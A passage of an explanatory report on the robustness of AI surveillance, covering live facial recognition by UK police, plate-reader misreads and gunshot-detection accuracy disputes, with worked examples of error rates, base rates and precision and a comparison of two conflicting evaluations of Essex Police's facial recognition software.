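# Robustness requirements for AI in surveillance and multimodal perception

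## What do AI surveillance systems do, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

AI surveillance is the use of machine-learning software to pick out people, vehicles or events in the signals from cameras, microphones and other sensors, usually fast enough for someone to act on the result. Police forces use it to look for wanted people in crowds or stolen cars in traffic, and some cities use it to listen for gunfire. Engineers call each kind of sensor signal, such as colour video, thermal video or sound, a modality. A multimodal system combines two or more modalities to make one decision, which is called fusion. Roughly speaking, a system is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those in which its developers built and tested it. Officers stop, search and arrest people based on these systems' output, so a system that works only in test conditions can do real harm.

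### From research to the street

At first, people monitored surveillance cameras by watching screens. *Audio Surveillance*, a research review by Crocco, Cristani and colleagues (2014), explains that installations with tens or hundreds of sensors produced more material than any operator could follow, so researchers automated the monitoring. Software that relied on video alone was easily disrupted by bad weather, sudden changes of light, reflections and shadows, and ordinary cameras were almost useless at night. Some groups turned to thermal cameras, which detect warm bodies against a colder background but work poorly when the two are close in temperature. Others tried microphones, which are cheap, need no light, pick up sound from every direction and catch shouts and gunshots that may leave no trace on video. Zhu and Huang (2007) introduced a collection of such work in *Multimodal Surveillance*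 and wrote that much remained to be done before it could succeed at scale in the real world.

Live facial recognition, the technology that did reach British streets at scale, uses colour video alone. It compares the faces in a live video feed with a watchlist of faces the police are looking for. According to the local news site South West Londoner, London's Metropolitan Police first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, have used it operationally since 2020, and in 2025 scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests. The entries in the force's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), add up to about 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October, with roughly 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. (The face counts are estimates, and someone who walks past twice presumably counts twice.) Eight of those deployments, on the carnival weekend at the end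 of August, account for some 293,000 faces and 129 arrests.

Most live facial recognition deployments use a van. In Croydon, between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on the street itself for the first time and made more than 170 arrests, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Other forces are following at a smaller scale. Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments over a year and made 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Greater Manchester Police report more than a million scans with one misidentification, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*.

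Surveillance is expanding in some places and being cut back in others. *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), a November 2026 issue of the news digest Crow's Nest, listed a new police command centre in Andhra Pradesh, India, that connects facial recognition to drones. It also listed two American towns, Lowell and Grand Blanc, that had voted to remove number-plate cameras made by Flock.

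### One face, from camera to arrest

The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes a deployment in Victoria, central London, on a Monday in May 2026. Within an hour, the software alerted an officer in a control van to a man on the street. Other officers questioned him briefly and let him go because the match concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. After a second alert half an hour later, two officers handcuffed a man in a hoodie and baseball cap. The police force's log for 11 May, which appears to be the same day, records an estimated 21,464 faces, a watchlist of 17,498 people, three alerts and one arrest.

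Each of those alerts results from a series of steps, most of which Essex Police (2026) described in a public policy, and each step can fail in its own way.

A facial recognition system first captures an image, but it can only use the part of the camera's view called the zone of recognition, the volume of space in which faces are sharp and large enough to compare. It misses people who walk around this zone, and in a crowd one head can hide another. Inside the zone, dim light, glare, rain or mist can spoil the image, as can a person wearing a head covering, smoking, eating or looking down. The system then compresses the image to save bandwidth and storage, which discards fine detail. This may remove texture that the software depends on, even if an officer looking at the picture notices no difference.

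Next, the software has to detect the faces in each frame. A setting caps how many it analyses at once, and it drops any face whose image is too poor to compare. Nobody learns of a face lost at this stage because it produces no alert, just like the face of a passer-by who is not on the list.

For each remaining face, the software computes a template, a set of numbers that describes the features, and compares it with the template of each person on the watchlist to get a similarity score. The stored picture matters as much as the live one. The Metropolitan Police build their watchlist mainly from custody photographs because CCTV stills are not accurate enough. Errors in the records matter too. If a record has the wrong name or an expired warrant, even a correct face match can lead officers to someone they have no reason to stop. Systems that look for objects and events use classification instead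 of matching. They sort an image or sound into a category such as "knife" or "gunshot" and also give a score.

The system produces an alert when a score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets in advance. The screen shows the live face beside the watchlist picture, and an officer compares the two, allows for the conditions and decides whether to approach. Officers do not catch every false match. In February 2024 the London system matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother, and officers stopped him, questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury after a search of stored images wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect, and held him for nearly ten hours. Biometric Update, which reports both cases, says officers made their own visual assessment before arresting Choudhury, so a resemblance that produces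 a false match can also mislead the person checking it.

After an alert, someone may or may not act on it. Only about half of London's 2026 alerts ended in an arrest, but an alert can be correct without leading to one, as with the first man in Victoria. Arrest counts can also make a system look better than it is. Suffolk's police reported four arrests from three deployments in August 2026, but two of those arrests came on a day when the software produced no alerts.

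### The other tasks

Police also match faces in two other ways. In a retrospective search, investigators submit a stored image after the event. In an operator-initiated search, an officer photographs someone and checks the picture on the spot. In both, police choose whom to search for, whereas live recognition scans everyone who crosses the zone.

Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, often in infrared as well as visible light, convert the plate to text and look it up in a list. One misread character can identify the wrong car. Person re-identification systems judge whether sightings from different cameras or times show the same person. The face is often too small to use, so they rely on clothing and build, which makes a change of coat a serious problem. Video anomaly detection finds unusual events such as fights or falls. Nobody can list every such event in advance, so developers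 typically train the software on ordinary footage and have it flag anything that differs. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well that footage represents ordinary activity. Weapon detection systems look for the shape of a gun or knife in video, or use other sensors at an entrance, such as metal detectors.

Gunshot detection applies the same chain to sound, as the early stages described by Crocco and colleagues show. The software first separates unexpected sounds from the background, most simply by cutting the recording into short windows and discarding those whose energy is below a threshold. This method fails in a car park, where loud engines are part of the background, and a fixed window can split a single bang in two. The remaining audio goes to a classifier. With several microphones in different places, the system can also estimate where the sound came from, although echoes make this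 less precise than video tracking.

### Accurate, reliable, robust, trustworthy

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines accuracy, reliability and robustness. Its wording comes from ISO/IEC, the joint work of the two main international standards organisations. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", so unlike reliability it covers changes in conditions.

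ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft standard on testing neural networks, goes further and asks for performance "under any circumstances". The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex hosted by the European Defence Agency, attributes nearly the same phrase to an earlier ISO/IEC standard. No system can literally meet this requirement, since an ordinary camera captures no usable image in total darkness. The draft's test procedure is more useful. Developers must name the disturbances they expect, set a limit for each, and measure how far performance drops, including when disturbances occur together. A testable definition therefore has to include limits, such as that a robust system keeps its performance within stated limits when conditions differ, accidentally or deliberately, from those of development.

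The draft also separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a camera on a London high street, rain is difficult but inside the domain. Moving the same software to a thermal camera takes it outside. A change in the mix of people can also matter. If a system performs differently on men and women, and its developers tested it on equal numbers of each, its overall performance will shift in a place where 80% of the people are men, even though it treats each individual as before.

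Trustworthiness is the broadest of the four. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", but doesn't specify whose expectations count when, for example, a police commander wants arrests and a passer-by doesn't want to be stopped by mistake. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base and adds safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. Kshirsagar, in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, argues that trustworthiness is a property of the whole system, including the people in it, rather than of any single algorithm. A system is trustworthy if people are justified in relying on it, which requires robustness, fairness, security, honest reporting of uncertainty and accountability. The official definitions may still change, since NIST is revising its framework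 and two other texts are still drafts: the ISO/IEC text on neural networks and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), a quality model for AI systems on which consultation closed in March 2026.

A hypothetical camera at a station entrance shows how the four properties differ. In daylight tests it finds nine of every ten people on the watchlist and rarely picks out anyone else, so it is accurate. It does the same every day for a year, so it is reliable. At dusk it finds only five in ten, so it is not robust. The supplier might fix this with better lighting and retraining, but the public would still have no good reason to rely on the system if nobody controlled who may search it or checked whether it errs more often for some groups than for others. It is also easy to make a system robust but not accurate, since one that never raises an alert performs the same in fog as in sunshine.

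### Three sources of failure

The most common source of failure is a change in conditions, such as fading light, a dirty lens, a denser crowd, or a switch to a different camera model. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use.

Average performance is an adequate measure of robustness to rain and dusk, but it is close to useless for deliberate deception, because an opponent looks for the worst case and uses it. Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) includes a test in which researchers tricked Flock's plate readers by covering a car in patterns designed to confuse them.

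A surveillance system can also work as designed while someone misuses it. Officers in four American police departments faced investigation, charges or arrest over misuse of number-plate data, according to the November digest from Crow's Nest. The cameras may have read every plate correctly. NIST extends robustness to unanticipated uses and asks that a system limit harm to people in such settings. An accuracy test will never detect this kind of failure, but access controls and audits might. The boundary between proper use and misuse can be hard to draw. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, and whether that falls within the purpose of a tool for finding wanted people is a political question.

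### Counting errors and setting the threshold

For a watchlist system there are two ways to be wrong, a miss and a false alert, and each has its own rate. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of passages by people on the watchlist that raise a correct alert. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of passages by people not on the watchlist that raise an alert. Essex Police illustrate them with a TPIR of 90%, nine alerts for ten wanted people, and an FPIR of 0.1%, one false alert per thousand passers-by. (They divide false alerts by everyone who passes, which comes to nearly the same thing.)

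Two other measures, recall and precision, apply to any detector. Recall is the share of real events that raise an alert, and for a watchlist it equals TPIR. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The table assumes that people on a watchlist pass the camera 10 times and everyone else passes it 10,000 times. The middle row uses the two Essex rates, and the other rows are invented to show the effect of moving the threshold.

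| Threshold | Wanted: alert | Wanted: missed | Others: false alert | Others: no alert | TPIR | FPIR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 60 | 9,940 | 100% | 0.6% | 14% |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9,990 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| High | 6 | 4 | 1 | 9,999 | 60% | 0.01% | 86% |

The trade-off arises because the scores overlap. Two pictures of the same person usually score high and pictures of two different people usually score low, but a blurred image of a wanted man may score below a sharp image of his brother. Any threshold the operator chooses will therefore misclassify some pairs. Raising it reduces false alerts but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better images or a better algorithm can reduce both errors at once, by separating the two groups of scores. Poor light typically lowers the scores of genuine matches, so a threshold chosen at noon can produce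 many more misses at dusk.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the system compares every face with every entry. If each comparison with the wrong person has an independent probability $f$ of exceeding the threshold, a passer-by who is not on a list of $N$ people sets off a false alert with probability $1-(1-f)^N$. When $Nf$ is small, this is about $Nf$, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts.

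London's figures look very good by these measures. The force kept its threshold at 0.64 throughout the 2026 log, which lists only 17 of roughly 2,880 alerts as false. That is a precision of about 99.4% and an FPIR of around one in 270,000. But the force classified the alerts itself, and it counted some as true even though officers never confirmed the match by speaking to the person. The log also contains errors (one row gives a false alert rate of 0.00008% where its own counts work out at 0.008%), though none large enough to change the overall result.

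The log has no column for misses, so nobody can calculate a TPIR from it. A high threshold would produce very few false alerts, as seen here, but would also let an unknown number of wanted people walk past undetected. Police in Norwich scanned more than 7,000 passers-by in November 2026 without a match, which could equally mean that no wanted people passed or that the system missed several.

To measure how often a system misses people on its watchlist, testers need to know which of those people passed the camera. Essex Police add officers or staff volunteers to a test watchlist, have them walk through the zone at the start of a deployment, and compare the number of passages with the number of alerts. This is the right kind of test, but it probably understates the miss rate. The volunteers know about the camera and have no reason to avoid it, and a test at the start of a deployment can't account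 for later changes in lighting and crowds.

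## Why can most alerts be false when the error rate is low?

A face-matching system that wrongly flags only one passer-by in 6,000 can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. That error rate, the false positive identification rate (FPIR), is the share of people not on the watchlist who are wrongly flagged, whereas precision is the share of alerts that are correct. When very few passers-by are on the watchlist, false alerts can outnumber correct ones even if the FPIR is low.

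### From error rates to precision

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software has a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89% and an FPIR of 0.017%, rates that testers have measured on software British police use. It raises correct alerts for about nine of the 10 people on the watchlist (10 × 0.89 = 8.9). It also raises false alerts for 0.017% of the other 99,990, which is 17 people. About nine of the 26 alerts are correct, so precision is 34%, and an officer who acts on every alert will approach the wrong person about two times out of three. If the FPIR falls to 0.002%, there are two false alerts and precision rises to 82%.

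The general formula uses the base rate $p$, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPIR}}{p \times \text{TPIR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPIR}}$$

Dividing correct alerts by false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

$$\frac{\text{correct alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPIR}}{\text{FPIR}}$$

The first factor depends on the crowd, and the second on the software and its threshold. At the higher FPIR, the second factor is about 5,200, so most alerts are false whenever fewer than about one passer-by in 5,200 is on the list. In the example, one passer-by in 10,000 is on the list. Finding every wanted person (a perfect TPIR) would raise precision only from 34% to 37%.

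The table keeps TPIR at 89% and varies the other two quantities.

| People on the watchlist per 100,000 passers-by | Correct alerts | Precision at FPIR 0.017% (17 false alerts) | Precision at FPIR 0.002% (2 false alerts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5% | 31% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 34% | 82% |
| 100 | 89 | 84% | 98% |

A supplier could therefore truthfully quote the same error rates to two police forces, and one could get mostly correct alerts while the other got mostly false ones. London's reported precision of 99.4% is due partly to its base rate and partly to its software. By the Metropolitan Police's own classification, there was one correct alert for roughly every 1,600 faces in 2026, so wanted people were at least six times as common as in the example. With an FPIR of 0.017%, the same deployments would have produced about 790 false alerts instead of 17, and precision would have been 78%.

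### Longer watchlists

Precision also depends on the length of the watchlist, because a longer list raises the FPIR. If each of $N$ pictures has an independent probability $f$ of falsely matching a passer-by, then, as before:

$$\text{FPIR} = 1-(1-f)^N$$

If $f$ is 1.7 in 100 million, a list of 1,000 pictures gives an FPIR of 0.0017% and a list of 10,000 gives 0.017%. The two rates in the example could therefore come from the same software at the same threshold, with one list ten times as long as the other. A list of 100,000 gives 0.17%, and with 10 million pictures the software would wrongly flag about 16% of passers-by. Proportional growth would give 17%, but some people falsely match several pictures and still count only once.

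Real comparisons aren't fully independent. A man whose brother is on the list is much more likely to be falsely matched to his brother's picture than to any of thousands of pictures of strangers. But $Nf$ is still an upper limit on the FPIR if $f$ is the average over all passers-by and pictures, because every false alert requires at least one false match.

A longer list reduces precision only if the people added are less likely to walk past than those already on it. Say the police double a list of 10,000. If the new people are as likely to pass as the old ones, correct and false alerts both double and precision stays at 34%. If the new people all live in another city and never pass, correct alerts stay at nine, false alerts rise to 34, and precision drops to 21%. Cutting the list to 1,000 gives the 82% in the example only if the police keep all 10 people who are going to pass. If they cut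 at random, they will probably keep one of them, and precision will be about a third.

### Misread number plates

A misread license plate can accidentally match an entry on a plate reader's watchlist, which police call a hot list. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and felonies that Flock's cameras sent them in 2023 and 2024. According to the Roseville Police Department, 1,011 of them (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct, a precision of 29%. No misread led to a stop or an arrest, which the department credits to the staff who check each alert. In February 2026, however, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's plate, and officers detained a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026).

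The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all plates read. Most misread plates match nothing on the hot list, so they trigger no alert. According to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions and partly blames Roseville's set-up for the errors. The city had older hardware, mounted its cameras higher and farther from the traffic than Flock recommends, and photographed only the backs of cars. It chose rear views to avoid recording drivers' faces, so this privacy measure may have made the readings worse.

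Even 96% accuracy per character can leave many plates misread. A standard California plate has seven characters. If errors are independent, the camera reads all seven correctly with probability $0.96^7$, or about 75%, and makes at least one error on the other quarter of plates. If the errors cluster on a few dirty or blurred plates, fewer plates are affected, but at least 4% still contain an error.

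A rough calculation shows how that could lead to mostly false alerts. Suppose the cameras read a million plates, of which 100 are on the hot list. They read 75 of those correctly and misread about 250,000 ordinary plates. The usual California format of a digit, three letters and three digits allows about 176 million combinations. If the hot list contains 100,000 of them, a random misreading has about one chance in 1,760 of matching a listed plate. That makes 142 false alerts and 75 true ones, a precision of 35%. The size of the list and the number of listed cars are invented, and real misreadings aren't random, so the similarity to Roseville's 29% is a coincidence. The cameras would also miss 25 of the 100 listed cars. Roseville's police recorded misses too, including vehicles wanted in connection with mailbox burglaries and a deli break-in, according to Davis Vanguard, a Californian news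 site.

Errors can also repeat, so a second alert about the same car is weak confirmation of the first. Flock's cameras read a 9 as an 8 on one Roseville driver's plate at least six times, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). The driver agreed to remove a plate cover that officials suspected of causing the problem, but the false alerts continued.

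Flock says Roseville's cameras have improved significantly since the review. The police haven't confirmed this, and say their data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. Davis Vanguard reports that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in one week of April 2025 were wrong, but that sample is too small to establish a trend. Flock also says that police report only nine in every million of its alerts as inaccurate, a claim that the trade magazine Security Management could not verify. Roseville's rate is more than 700,000 in every million. Both figures could be accurate, since Flock's includes only reported errors.

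### How many alerts make one car?

Oakland's police reported 1,099,837 plate-reader alerts for 2025 from 638,747,333 reads by 290 cameras, or about one alert for every 580 reads. The police explain in a memo in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) that the cameras can read the same plate many times a day, so both totals can count the same car more than once. A stolen car driven past ten cameras can add ten alerts.

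Oakland's total also includes alerts that its officers never receive. Stolen plates account for 620,331 of them and stolen vehicles for another 33,235, and the department has switched off notifications for both because it lacks the staff to respond. Another 330,905 came from other agencies' lists. That leaves about 115,000, nearly all from Oakland's own list, plus 3,779 for vehicles linked to felonies. (The memo labels that last figure as 2024's, but the 2025 categories only add up if it belongs to 2025.) The department credits plate readers with 162 arrests that year, or one for every 6,800 alerts. This ratio would be a very poor estimate of precision because of the repeated alerts and disabled notifications, and the memo doesn't give the number of misreads.

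In August and September 2025, cameras inside Los Angeles police cars raised 50,183 alerts about 5,911 different license plates, an average of more than eight alerts per plate, according to *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. Some alerts were repeats because several patrol cars drove to the same scene and each scanned the same vehicle.

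Repeated alerts for the same car can raise or lower precision. If a stolen car sets off ten correct alerts and an ordinary car sets off one false alert, precision is 91% when counted by alert and 50% when counted by car. Counting by alert is reasonable for estimating the workload of the staff who check the alerts, but estimating how many innocent drivers are at risk of a stop requires counting by car.

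The Los Angeles review also found errors that better cameras would not fix. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly but later found that the car wasn't stolen. Over the same period they recovered 337 stolen vehicles, so there was roughly one such mistake for every two recoveries. One cause is that the hot list is updated slowly, so a plate can stay on it after police have found the car. The inspector general counted alerts without saying how many led to a stop, and warned that the records were incomplete, although TechSpot describes the 161 cases as innocent people whom police pulled over.

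A carelessly entered plate can cause false alerts in the same way as a long watchlist, because it matches many cars. Someone stole New Jersey plates reading 34 03 DTM from a car dealer in Los Angeles, and the police report left out the two small middle digits, according to Techdirt's *Expansion Of Flock Camera Systems Is Leading To Even More False Positives* (2026). The entry "34 DTM" fits up to 100 plates. One of them, 34 10 DTM, was on a Range Rover that a motoring journalist was testing in Minnesota, where police tracked it for days and then boxed it in at a car park. Four other cars with similar plates were setting off alerts in the state that week. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes an explanation that Flock would have flagged the car even if the middle digits had been full size, because police often have only part of a plate and want an alert for every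 plate that fits. Matching partial plates this way is a deliberate choice to accept more false alerts in exchange for fewer misses.

### Gunshots

An officer can usually check whether a face or plate alert was right by looking at the person or the car, but a gunshot may leave nothing to look at. VerBruggen's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* describes how SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system detects loud percussive sounds that are likely to be gunfire and alerts the police after a brief review intended to limit false positives. If officers then find an empty street, the sound may have been a firework, somebody may have fired a gun, picked up the casings and left, or the system may have given a location one street away.

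The most widely quoted figures come from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Between January 2020 and May 2021, dispatchers sent Chicago's police to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts. The police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. EFF (2021), a digital-rights group, adds that only 2% of alerts led to a written report of an investigatory stop. It also cites a 2021 MacArthur Justice Center study, which found that 86% of police responses to ShotSpotter alerts produced no case report.

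Many critics treat the remaining 90% as false alarms. A brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) cites the MacArthur study as evidence of "false positive" reports. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) attributes an "extremely high false positive rate" to ShotSpotter. Strictly, a false positive rate is the share of harmless bangs that set off an alert, so calculating it requires counting the harmless bangs that didn't. Chicago's deputy inspector general, Deborah Witzburg, described her office's findings as "not about technological accuracy", according to EFF.

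A little algebra shows how much the Chicago data leave open. Let $e$ be the share of alerts after which police find evidence, and $r$ the probability that they find evidence when somebody really did fire a gun. If police never find such evidence at a false alarm, then $e = \text{precision} \times r$, and so:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{e}{r}$$

With $e$ at 9.1%, precision is 91% if police find evidence after a tenth of real shootings, and 18% if they find it after half. The inspector general didn't measure $r$, so the data fit any precision from 9% to 100%. Better records might narrow that range. The inspector general's office complained that the police department's record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of the technology, according to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*.

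SoundThinking denies that its system produces many false alerts. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. This defence is circular, because the dispute is about whether the alerts are right. A live-fire test is better evidence, since the testers know when and where each shot was fired. Pittsburgh's police ran one for *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), which was written by ShotSpotter employees who own part of the company. But such a test measures only how many real shots the system detects and how well it locates them. Precision also depends on how often fireworks and backfiring cars set the system off over an ordinary year, which the test can't measure.

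Detroit has had a similar dispute. Tian An Wong and Divya Ramjee, two of the researchers who studied the city's first ShotSpotter deployment, describe their results in an article republished by BridgeDetroit. Police recovered at least one firearm after 798 of 5,853 alerts (13.6%) and made an arrest after only two. One would expect far more than two arrests from 798 gun recoveries, so the police records may well omit some arrests. Wong says arrests are a poor measure of the system's success.

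SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate*, a reply to press coverage of the Detroit figures, cites 373 arrests in 2024 and says police find shell casings after roughly 12% of alerts. Detroit's police chief has given both 78 and 256 as the number of arrests in 2025. These figures cover later years and a larger area than the study, so they don't necessarily contradict it. The casings figure has the same limitation as Chicago's 9%, because nobody knows how many real shootings leave casings that officers can find.

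SoundThinking's main argument is that about 90% of gunfire in Detroit never leads to a 911 call, so police wouldn't respond to that gunfire without the microphones. This is a serious point if the figure is right, but an estimate made by counting alerts with no matching call would count every false alarm as an unreported shooting. Calls may also be a less reliable check on alerts once the microphones are in place. Wong and Ramjee's team found that 911 reports of gunfire fell by 47% in the areas with ShotSpotter, then returned to their earlier level after about a year. The Ford School puts the fall at 42.1% and attributes it to people reporting less, not to less shooting. If so, many correct alerts in that first year would have had no matching call.

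Other studies test whether the system improves policing, which is separate from whether its alerts are true. The Detroit researchers found no measurable effect on average response times or rates of non-fatal shootings, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter*. The same article reports that SoundThinking credits its product with a 26% reduction in Detroit's fatal shootings. In its own reply, however, the company says that ShotSpotter is not a tool for reducing gun violence and that critics judge it by the wrong standard.

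In Chicago, the sociologist Robert Vargas found that police reached the most serious 911 calls four minutes faster in the six months after the city dropped ShotSpotter, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). Officers may have been faster because they no longer had to drive to thousands of alerts where they found nothing. The company SoundThinking objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that Vargas published no methodology, had no peer review and ignored seasonal changes in crime. The last objection matters most, since a quiet season could look like an improvement in a before-and-after comparison. The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (2026) adds that the study didn't look at gunshots. Vargas replies that the city bought the system to reduce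 crime in general, but agrees that his study can't "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

San José appears to be the only American city that requires its police to publish accuracy data for gunshot detection, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*. If other cities do the same, their figures will depend heavily on how police classify alerts where officers find nothing. Counting these alerts as false would understate precision, counting them as true would overstate it, and leaving them out would discard most of the alerts in a city like Chicago.

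## Do laboratory results hold on the street, and for everyone?

Two teams tested Essex Police's live facial recognition software at the same threshold and measured very different true positive identification rates (TPIRs). The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a TPIR of 89%, so the software missed about one in nine passages by people on the watchlist. University of Cambridge researchers measured 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, so it missed about half. Both teams found that the software recognised Black men most often, but only the Cambridge team found a statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

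### The two tests

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national institute for measurement, tested version Apollo 4 of the software, made by the Israeli company Corsight. It used video that police had recorded in July and August 2022 during four deployments in London and one in Cardiff. There, 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets walked past the cameras about ten times each, for a total of 3,988 passes. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge at every pass, so the testers knew who had passed and when. They also photographed each participant on the day, to the standard of a good custody picture.

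To measure the TPIR, NPL put these photographs on a watchlist with about 180,000 real custody pictures. It then removed the participants' photographs and ran the video again. Any alert for a participant in the second run had to be false, so NPL used these alerts to calculate the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts | Participants who caused them | Expected FPIR with 18,000 pictures |
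|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

NPL extrapolated the last column by dividing the FPIR it measured by ten, because the list would be a tenth as long. The rate for threshold 55, which Essex uses, is therefore based on seven false alerts from three people.

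The Cambridge researchers, led by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, tested the system live. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans during a real deployment in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The researchers recorded 2,251 observations, about 12 per actor, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

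### Why did one test find so many more people?

A gap of nearly 39 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. The standard error, roughly how far a result would typically move if the testers repeated the study with new participants, is 0.9 points for NPL. For Cambridge it is under four points, even if each actor was either always recognised or always missed, so that the 12 walks add no information. The gap is about ten times the combined standard error.

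The length of the watchlist can't explain the difference either. NPL's list was about 90 times as long as Essex's, which typically has about 2,000 pictures. A longer list gives the software more chances to pick the wrong person, so if length had any effect, it should have lowered NPL's figure.

A difference between software versions is harder to rule out. The force's *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) dates NPL's testing to May 2025, three months after the Chelmsford trial, and does not include the software version used in the Cambridge work. An update can change how the software assigns scores, so a threshold of 55 may not have meant the same thing in both tests. But NPL measured a TPIR of 83% even at a threshold of 63, so a shift of a few points would not be enough to explain the difference in results. Running the Chelmsford version on NPL's video would show whether the software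 version is responsible.

Conditions probably account for much more. All five of NPL's recording days were bright and sunny, yet its TPIR ranged from 84% to 93% from day to day. On Oxford Street it was 84% on 7 July and 91% a week later. If fine summer days can differ by that much, a February day in Chelmsford could easily be worse, when the light is low and hats and scarves hide parts of faces.

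NPL's participants were also unusually easy to recognise. Staff told them to walk through the zone of recognition and not to look down at their phones. Two cameras covered the zone, and every watchlist picture was new. Wanted people do not cooperate like this, and police may have only an old or poor photograph of them.

Small faces are another possible cause. At the time of the Cambridge test, Essex's system tried to recognise any live face at least 50 pixels in size. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites American forensic guidance that facial recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes alone. A system that accepts much smaller faces will process more people, but many of them may score too low to trigger an alert.

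Jennings describes separate evidence from Essex's streets. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, Essex Police replayed that day's video at a threshold of 40. The software flagged nine people, the original five and four others who looked like people on the watchlist. Since one of the original five was the false alert, the live system had apparently found four of eight wanted people, close to Cambridge's figure of one half.

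But nobody stopped the four new people to confirm who they were, and a lower threshold produces more false alerts. At NPL's rates for threshold 40, comparing 39,401 faces with 1,322 pictures would produce about eight false alerts if the crowd had the same ethnic mix as NPL's participants, and about one if everyone in it were white. Some of the four may well have been false matches, so the replay only weakly supports the Cambridge figure.

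The difference most plausibly comes from a combination of worse conditions, less cooperative subjects and different camera positions, and perhaps a change of software version. If so, NPL's 89% is a fair estimate of what the software can do with good pictures on a sunny day, and Cambridge's 50.7% is a better estimate of how Essex's vans performed in early 2025. The county's data ethics committee suggested that the force bring the two teams together to explain the difference, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

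### Why was only one difference significant?

At threshold 55, NPL measured a TPIR of 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men. For men and women together, it was 90.8% for Black participants and 87.6% for white participants. Cambridge found a wider gap. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past, the system would recognise about ten more of the Black people. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) says the system was 27% more likely to recognise Black people than others, which works out at recognition rates of roughly 60% and 48%.

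By convention, a difference is significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when the groups don't really differ. In practice the gap has to be about twice its standard error. NPL's figures for Black and white participants each have a standard error of 1.5 points, so:

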